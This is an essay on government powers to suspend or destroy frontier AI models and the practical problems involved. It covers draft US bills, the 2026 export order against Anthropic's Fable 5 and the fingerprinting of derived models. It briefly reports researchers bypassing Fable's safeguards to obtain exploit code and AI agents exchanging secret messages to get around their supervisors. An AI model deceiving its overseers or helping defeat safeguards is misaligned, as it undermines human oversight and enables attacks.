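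In the 2024 version, a model counts as "high-concern" if it has an ability that could pose a major security risk or is at or near the frontier. Developers would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. When scoring an application to hold weights, officials would consider how dangerous the weights were, how well the applicant protected them from theft, whether it knew its customers' real identities, and whether it gave access only to other permit holders. Panels of three, chosen at random, would decide within 60 days. A rejected applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

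thezvi, who supports most of the bill's aims, is uneasy about how much discretion this gives officials. The bill sets no pass mark, and the scoring for every permit takes the applicant's reputation into account. A company could meet every technical requirement and still lose because officials disliked its owner. On the other hand, some companies will look for gaps in any fixed set of rules, and if officials can't consider who is applying, the rules have to be strict enough for the least responsible applicant.

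The draft also lets the President declare an emergency over a security risk from AI. The emergency could last up to a year, or longer if Congress approved. During it, the government could suspend permits, restrict access to hardware, halt all frontier development and seize weights. It could also take other actions the new agency considered necessary against an imminent risk, as long as they were consistent with the statute. The draft does not list destruction, so an official who wanted to use the clause on other actions to destroy a model would have to explain why the listed power to seize it was not enough.

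This power would matter most for older models. The draft exempts existing systems from its permit requirements, so the government might be able to take their weights only in an emergency.

Anyone who defied an emergency order, or trained a model after officials had refused a permit, would face 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit would carry only six months to a year. thezvi dislikes that this gives developers who expect a refusal an incentive not to apply.

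Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the draft an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" (a requirement to get government permission before publishing). thezvi thinks such critics object to nearly every AI bill, and defends the emergency power in particular, arguing that in a real emergency a president would try to stop the dangerous project anyway, so it would be better for Congress to decide the terms in advance. This is a good argument for having some emergency power, but it doesn't justify letting one last for a year without the approval of Congress or a judge.

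### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any that existed. The bill would also pause work on models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such models.

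A person who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which the news site MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and loss of their charters. This is the heaviest penalty in any of these texts. Dissolving a company doesn't erase its models, so the department would have to secure the weights before a liquidator sold the servers.

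The definition of superintelligence changed between Sanders and Casar's announcement in September and the text unveiled on 23 September. The summary issued with the announcement covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that could easily be modified to do so. In the later text, according to Stan, a system has to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

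The earlier wording would quite possibly have banned OpenAI's Astra, which launched on 3 September, the day of the announcement. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI equal to human reasoning. Such a system would match human performance without exceeding it, so the later wording would give OpenAI a better defence.

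That defence would depend on which people the department used for comparison. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 80 of 100 cognitive tasks, but beats the best specialist on only 15. It would be superintelligent by the first comparison and far from it by the second. Leading models already outperform most adults at mathematics, programming, translation and general knowledge. The case that the ban would cover models already on sale is therefore good if "human" means an average adult, but weak if it means the best specialist. Congress should specify the comparison in the text, because otherwise the department would have to decide whether to destroy products that millions of people use.

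The bill would probably affect existing models even under the narrower comparison, because it separately bans systems with any of six warning traits. These include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The sponsors' description of the OpenAI escape supports this, since agents that exchange secret messages to get around their supervisors are deceiving them.

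A developer might not have to destroy a model with one of these traits if it could remove the dangerous capability under the department's supervision. This may be possible for some traits. For example, a developer can take away the tools that let an agent change its own code. Removing the ability to deceive is much harder, because a model uses the same ability to write dialogue for a dishonest character.

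"Uplift" needs a baseline like the one in the Romney bill. Without one, a model that clearly explained a standard chemistry textbook might count as helping to design a weapon.

### Existing weights under a treaty

The Sanders–Casar bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Such an agreement would have to deal with weights that countries already hold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and track the chips used for training. It is meant to preserve access to current AI applications, so most existing models would stay in use.

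This is a weaker demand than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under international inspection. It is weaker because inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, but a government could hide a terabyte of weights in a desk drawer. A treaty that required destruction would put the countries that obeyed at a disadvantage, and nobody could be sure who had cheated.

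A cap on training still leaves a risk from the models countries keep. Someone could remove the safeguards from the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example using about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, well below the level at which monitoring would begin. The draft therefore works best if it takes effect before any country has a model dangerous enough to need destroying.

### What should trigger an order

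Supporters of an early trigger doubt that governments could recover from the first serious failure. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar rejected relying on companies' voluntary commitments, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support shows that some people inside the industry share the fear, but not that the bill's definitions would identify the right models.

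Critics emphasise the benefits people would lose. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026), Daniel Castro, the president of a Washington technology think tank, argues that more capable models could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. He would rather have regulators monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems, as ITIF's *Banning AI superintelligence would be a historic mistake* (2025) explains. That statement from December 2025 also described current AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats", which is hard to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face. The argument about lost benefits still stands. It is strongest against a permanent ban, which could prevent a medical treatment from ever being discovered, and weaker against a suspension that deprives users of a model for a week.

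Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, endorsed the Kill Switch Act in July but declined to endorse the ban in September, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary". The positions are consistent because an official can reverse a mistaken suspension within days.

The evidence an official needs should depend on how reversible the order is and how reversible the harm from waiting would be. The Kill Switch Act requires too much evidence, because officials must wait for a completed incident even though the order leaves the weights intact. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow irreversible destruction on the basis of a disputed definition, which is too little. A credible risk should be enough to suspend a hosted model for a short time or to delay the publication of weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Destruction should require proof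 that the model is dangerous and that neither removing the dangerous capability nor locking the weights away would be adequate.

Test results are the hardest evidence to fit into such a scheme. They can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but if a company could lose its model over a bad result, it would have a reason to run easier tests. The Kill Switch Act removes that incentive by excluding whatever happens in a test. A better rule would let an authority use a bad result to delay a release or require further safeguards, but not to impose a fine or order destruction. Companies would still have some incentive to run easier tests, so the authority would also need to run some of its own.

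Officials will need some discretion under any of these rules, because no legislature can list every way a model might become dangerous. A time limit would constrain that discretion better than a longer list of incidents. For example, an order could lapse after 30 days unless a court found enough evidence to extend it. The government would then have to produce its evidence while the company could still restart the model and win back its customers.

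## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both off worldwide that night. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the licence requirement would last until the department revised or rescinded it. The department did so 18 days later.

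### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws.

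Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but kept its older models in service.

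Freifeld, who saw the letter, reported for Reuters that Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Bloomberg published the full text on 16 June. The letter did not include the evidence, and Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern.

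The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. Both accounts could be true, because a company may well refuse to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users on verbal evidence alone.

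### The conditions of return

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

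By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic redirected those requests to an older model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, examined the safeguards before and after the change.

Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

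- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- prompt notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

It is unclear how far Lutnick made these promises a condition of lifting the order. His letter of 26 June cited a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. He also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

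Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's own small model. If that is right, the report's evidence suggests that shutting Fable down denied a foreign intelligence service almost nothing. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had reported. They do not rule out a more determined attacker getting further with the same method.

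### One holder, and nothing erased

The order worked within hours because Anthropic, rather than its customers, held the weights. Even customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost access when Anthropic withdrew it. A similar letter would not have shut down downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among those that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests, and Lutnick could not have switched it off by writing to an American company.

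The order also left the weights intact, so Anthropic could repair the safeguards and restart the service a day after the controls ended. If Lutnick had ordered the weights destroyed on the same evidence, Anthropic would have had to retrain the model before offering the repaired version.

The nationality restriction was poorly matched to the danger, because a way past the safeguards works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied while leaving Fable open to every American, including anyone acting for a foreign government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that barring foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An order to suspend the public version until Anthropic fixed the reported flaw would have been simpler and more direct.

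### A licence requirement sent by letter

US export rules normally specify in advance which goods, software and technology need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the system, can also write privately to one company to say that a particular transaction now needs one. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

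Lutnick cited two powers. One is a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using such a finding to justify requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world.

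Four House members also questioned the procedure, asking in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The department's position is easier to defend under the military-intelligence regulation than under the section on emerging technologies that the members asked about.

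### Whether answering a prompt exports a model

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a chip company that shows restricted designs to a Canadian engineer in San Jose has exported them to Canada. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons under the rule.

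To apply this rule to Fable's users, the Commerce Department has to show that the model is controlled technology and that using it releases that technology. Rozenshtein separates three things the department might be trying to control.

Treating the weights as technology is the easiest position to defend, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them directly, not Anthropic's users.

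The department could also argue that some of the model's answers are technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This argument avoids the dispute over release because a user plainly receives an answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Most answers, such as a cover letter or a translated menu, could not meet the definition.

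That leaves access to the running model, which is what the order stopped. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. The Harvard Law Review argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply sees nothing of how the model works. BIS also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules, as long as the provider transferred no source code or technology. All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

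The department's best reply is that access gives away much of what the controls are meant to protect if a foreign laboratory can use distillation, training a good imitation of Fable on millions of its answers. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Distillation is probably a greater danger than this comparison suggests, because it can be cheap and does not require the copier to understand the original. Even so, that danger would justify limits on bulk querying better than a ban on a foreigner asking a single question.

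In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that authority now. A court might give the bill little weight, since Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt. The earlier opinions are stronger evidence because they come from BIS itself. Overall, the department has a good claim to authority over the weights, an arguable claim over some of the models' answers, and a weak claim over ordinary use.

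### Informational materials and the customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it would also seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claims a contractual right to use the model. It also argues that the government exceeded its authority under both the 2018 act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main basis for US sanctions.

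The Berman Amendment, an exemption in the emergency-powers act, stops the government from using the act to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion argues that Fable and its answers qualify. An answer in plain English is fairly close to a printed page, but a model that also operates software fits the category less well. Legion's larger problem is that Lutnick relied on the 2018 act, which has no such exemption. Legion would need to persuade the court that the order depended on emergency powers, or that the same limit applies anyway.

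The export regulations have a parallel exception for software already distributed widely. Harvard Law Review describes it as a plausible defence for Anthropic. It seems a better defence for developers that publish their weights, because anyone could use Fable but nobody outside Anthropic's control could obtain a copy. If courts apply the exception to published weights, export controls will be weakest against the models whose copies are hardest to recover.

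No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to cancel. Legion can reply that he reserved the right to impose new requirements. The 2018 act also largely exempts export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore has to show that Lutnick exceeded his powers, and showing that his decision was unreasonable may not be enough. The letter's secrecy and the lack of a hearing raise separate constitutional questions.

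### The case for acting early

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, defended the order as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable could work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

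Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, makes the argument more generally. A government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. He contrasts this with controlling a model only if it lets an adversary do more than existing tools allow. Anthropic's comparison with other models relies on this second standard. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Hoefer points out that the broader approach is also easier to administer, because officials need not know what every other model can do. That convenience could lead them to restrict almost any advanced model.

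Critics also suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, during a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. On 28 August a federal judge found the designation "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling makes the suspicion more reasonable but does not establish Lutnick's motive. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

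Officials probably had enough reason for a short suspension while CAISI examined Amazon's report, but they had too little for an open-ended one, particularly since CAISI, by Anthropic's account, found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a standard process for evaluating such reports and of remedies proportionate to the findings. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced five weeks later, would not have filled this gap. A user getting past a model's safeguards is not one of the four incidents the Act lists, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could not have suspended Fable under it.

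### Voluntary review under an unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a review of advanced models before release. The Federation of American Scientists describes it as the first federal framework of its kind. Developers may submit an unreleased model to the government up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it ahead of the public. The order rules out mandatory licensing. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the order also creates a government benchmark for recognising dangerous models, which a mandatory system would need.

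The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers. The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only as they see fit. Officials finished the detailed framework around 1 August and showed it to a group of companies, which agreed to it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it. A small laboratory outside that group may therefore not know whether its next model is covered. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the executive order does not itself make the framework secret.

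Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this is de facto licensing. His main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and launched it generally after officials approved in July. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen its main rival lose two products. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president holding this power without published rules or court review, since an administration could give its political allies early access or hold back a favoured company's competitor. The Foundation for American Innovation is more sympathetic to the administration's technology policy, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same charge,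 describing the system as involuntary preapproval.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four government bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's concern that officials are choosing who may sell and buy the most capable models. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

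On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. It cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential advice, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which found no court ruling on those grounds.

The government's list of the withheld records includes the seven-page framework and 28 messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. The messages name the partners cleared to receive a model before its release. Officials took those names from customer lists that the companies had submitted. Approving a company's customers one by one is a large part of an export-licensing office's work, so the list supports Conner's description better than the framework's title, which begins with the word "Voluntary". For the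 review's legal authority, the government cited only a draft executive order dated 24 May.

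## Finding copies and recognising altered ones

Commerce Secretary Lutnick stopped Fable 5 without having to know where any copy was, because Anthropic closed the service itself. Officials who order a model's destruction need to find every copy, including compressed or retrained ones. They can probably do this inside one cooperative company, but almost certainly not for a popular open-weight model. A surviving copy of a very large model is still expensive to run.

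### Copies inside one company

If the law requires a custody record, the inspector starts with a list of copies. Otherwise the inspector has to build one from records the company keeps for other reasons, such as billing and backup.

| Where | Why copies are there | What an inspector could ask for | What the answer may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live servers | Every group of chips that answers users needs the weights in memory | The deployment list from the software that assigns models to machines | Files left on a server's disk after it moved to other work |
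| Training cluster | Engineers save checkpoints in case hardware fails | The log of every save and every deletion | Checkpoints that another team copied for its own research |
| Backups | Automatic schedules copy whole disks | The backup schedule, the retention periods and the catalogue of offline drives | Weights inside a disk image with an unrelated name |
| Cloud accounts | Cloud software copies files to other regions for speed and safety | From the cloud company: every account, region and stored volume | Accounts in the name of a subsidiary or an employee |
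| Staff machines | Researchers fine-tune, compress and test the model | Access logs showing who read the complete file | Drives that someone took home |
| Partners and customers | The developer installed the model there under contract | Contracts, delivery records and a sworn list of installations from each recipient | Copies on the recipient's own backups |

Even one company can have thousands of copies. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 400 gigabytes when stored at one byte per weight. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it and still have memory left for computation, so a service with 10,000 such chips can keep 1,250 copies loaded in memory. Those copies disappear when the operator cuts the power, but servers often also keep the files on a local disk so they can restart quickly.

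If engineers saved a checkpoint every four hours during the six weeks of training, they made 252 of them. They will have deleted most to save space. The inspector should compare the log of saves with the log of deletions, then look for any checkpoint with no recorded deletion.

Bills are of limited help in finding undeclared copies, because ordinary cloud storage costs roughly $20 a month per terabyte, which nobody would notice in the accounts of a company that spends billions on computing. An itemised list of stored volumes is a better check on what the developer declares, and the cloud company can supply it independently.

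Inspectors also have to worry about copies that somebody makes after learning of the order. A 1-terabyte file contains 8 × 10¹² bits, and a 10-gigabit link, which is common in data centres, carries 10¹⁰ bits a second:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the June letter, long enough for one such link to send out six complete copies of a one-terabyte model. An order should therefore forbid transfers from the moment the company receives it. Inspectors should also ask for records of outgoing traffic from the days before the order, though these will not show a copy that left on a portable drive. If the company refuses to provide the records, inspectors may need a search warrant.

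A company that has downloaded somebody else's open-weight model may not know that it has a copy. Hugging Face, the main distribution site, gives an organisation's administrators a dashboard that shows how much data each member has downloaded and the date of the last download, but not which models or files, according to its *Hub documentation*. A total of 800 gigabytes could be one large model or a hundred small ones, so an inspector would have to search the company's own disks.

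### What hosts know about open-weight copies

A list of who holds a model's weights can go out of date quickly, as Meta found in 2023. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta could not use its list of approved researchers to identify who was downloading the leaked files.

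In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program meant to run a LLaMA model on a MacBook with 4 bits per weight. Meta had announced LLaMA for vetted researchers about two weeks earlier. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls using llama.cpp at the time to run the 7-billion-parameter model on his laptop one night and the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning.

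Most developers of open-weight models now publish them openly, and their best evidence about copies is the download count, which is a poor measure of how many people have the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for a few chosen files, by default a small configuration file that describes the model. A program that only checks whether this file has changed adds one to the count without downloading any weights.

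The download count can also be far too low. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of about 1,500 open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) point out that a company can download a model once and run it on its own machines indefinitely. Cloud services may also keep a stored copy for their customers. Automated tests and bots, on the other hand, inflate the count by repeatedly downloading the same small models. Lambert and Brand find that downloads still track other measures of popularity well, so the figures are good for comparing models but much less useful for locating copies.

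A publisher on one of the site's most expensive plans can buy more detailed logs. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, each line records the time of a request, the country, the region or city, and a code computed from the user's account, or from their internet address if they weren't logged in. The publisher can use the codes to estimate how many separate people downloaded a model and where they were, but cannot recover names from them. Hugging Face needs the original account or address to compute the code, so an official looking for holders should ask Hugging Face rather than the publisher, and do so before it discards any records it has. Like Meta's list, even complete records would not show copies passed on after the first download.

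### How many derivatives one family can have

Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the largest family of open-weight models. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its own site, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Part of the difference may come from models on other sites, including Alibaba's ModelScope, and from private models, which Hugging Face cannot see.

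The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face figure had passed 170,000 by the end of November. That fits the rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day given in the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Spending ten minutes on each of the 170,000 would take one full-time official about 28,000 hours, or 14 years. Another 200 would appear every day, adding 33 hours of work.

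An order would normally concern one model. Alibaba has published more than 460 under the Qwen name, so each has about 370 derivatives on average, though popular ones will have far more. An official would first have to sort the derivatives by parent. Lambert and Brand did this for their study using a label on each model's page that names its parent. This method works only if the uploader is willing to disclose the parent, and someone hiding a banned model would leave the label out.

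Developers also make derivatives from other derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and finds 147 models over five generations, including the original. Eighteen were made directly from the original, of which five were fine-tuned and thirteen stored the weights in fewer bits. The other 128 came from those eighteen or their descendants, so an order that covered only direct derivatives would miss them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7 per cent of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models at least two steps from an original.

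Regulators could reasonably begin with the most popular versions. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports Hugging Face's August figures, which show that 1.5 per cent of the site's models account for 99.2 per cent of downloads and that 85.6 per cent have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Removing the most popular versions from public sites would reduce casual use considerably, but it would do much less to stop a determined user, who needs only one of the obscure versions.

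### Recognising an exact copy

When an inspector finds a large file on a server, the quickest test is to compute its hash. A common type of hash turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Identical files always give the same code, and the chance that two different files will do so is negligible, so a match with the registered model's hash is excellent evidence that the file is that model. Reading a terabyte from disk at 2 gigabytes a second takes a little over eight minutes, so an inspector could check a company's main storage in days.

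The absence of a match proves very little, because changing even one weight changes the hash. Most changes are innocent. Users routinely convert a model to run on a particular program or a smaller computer, and each conversion has its own hash. The original developer rarely makes these conversions. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the August report, reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the format that llama.cpp uses, of which Qwen itself had published 54. A register that held the hash of every file Qwen ever released would therefore lack the hashes of nearly all these conversions.

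### Recognising an altered copy

To recognise altered copies, an inspector needs a fingerprint, a measurement that stays similar when somebody modifies the model. Some methods take it from the weights or from the numbers that pass through the model as it works. As *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, explains, the tester extracts a list of numbers from each of the two models and calculates how similar the lists are, usually with this formula:

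similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

In this formula, a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists are in exact proportion and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The tester must choose a threshold above which to call one model a derivative of the other, and can set it by measuring models known to be unrelated.

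This works when the inspector has the suspect files, for example on a seized server. If the suspect model is behind a hosted service, the inspector can usually see only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for this case. The tester sends the suspect and the banned model many random prompts and counts how often their outputs agree. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, because many prompts have only a few sensible continuations, so the tester also measures how often that happens. Suppose the suspect chooses the same next word as the banned model on 620 of 1,000 prompts. That would be good evidence of descent if unrelated models agreed with the banned model on 400 to 450 prompts, but not if they agreed on around 600.

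The published accuracy figures are encouraging, but the tests behind them are small. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares patterns of attention, the part of a model's calculation that sets how much each word draws on the others. It tested the method on 33 unrelated models and 36 derivatives of Meta's Llama-2-7B that other developers had fine-tuned, trained on human preferences, pruned or merged. At a threshold of 0.25, the method recognised all 36 derivatives, but about 18 per cent of the models it flagged were unrelated. That works out at 8 false alarms among the 33 unrelated models, or 24 per cent. With so few unrelated models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 13 and 41 per cent.

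A false-alarm rate of 24 per cent is far too high for searching a large collection. Suppose officials test 1,000 models, 50 of which are derived from the banned one. They would find all 50, but would also flag about 230 of the other 950, so fewer than one in five flagged models would be real derivatives. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but would probably miss some derivatives. The right balance depends on what happens to a flagged model. Asking its owner for training records does little harm, so false alarms are tolerable at that stage, but erasing the model based on the test alone would be indefensible.

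*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that fingerprints a model using the internal pattern associated with refusing a request. In a test on 76 derivatives from six families, the method matched every one to the right family. Matches were clearest for compressed models and least clear for merged ones. The average similarity among eight independently trained models was below 0.01.

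However, the family test always chose the closest of the six families, so it would also have matched a model from a seventh. The 100 per cent result therefore does not show how often the method would wrongly match an unrelated model. The eight independent models are more relevant, and their near-zero scores are encouraging, but they provide only 28 pairs. An authority would need to test the method on several hundred unrelated models before relying on it.

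The size of the models tested is another reason for caution. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested a different method on models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and AttnDiff's derivatives all came from a 7-billion-parameter model. Frontier models can be more than a hundred times larger. The methods may work just as well on them, since a larger model gives the tester more to measure, but the authority would need evidence of that before taking a company to court.

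*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* also uses popular public derivatives, whose makers seldom have a reason to disguise the models' origins. Heavy alteration weakens every kind of fingerprint, whether or not the person altering the model intends it. Extensive further training leaves less of the parent model to detect, and a merged model has several parents. The studies therefore show how well fingerprints work on ordinary derivatives, and officials should expect them to work less well on models that someone is trying to disguise.

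### When one model learns from another's answers

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released a model called Alpaca. For less than $600, they had fine-tuned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca's weights descended from LLaMA's, so a fingerprint of LLaMA's weights would probably identify it. It had none of OpenAI's weights, but had learned much of its way of answering from OpenAI's model. A court order to destroy LLaMA and all its copies would clearly have covered Alpaca, but an order against OpenAI's model would have been much harder to apply to it.

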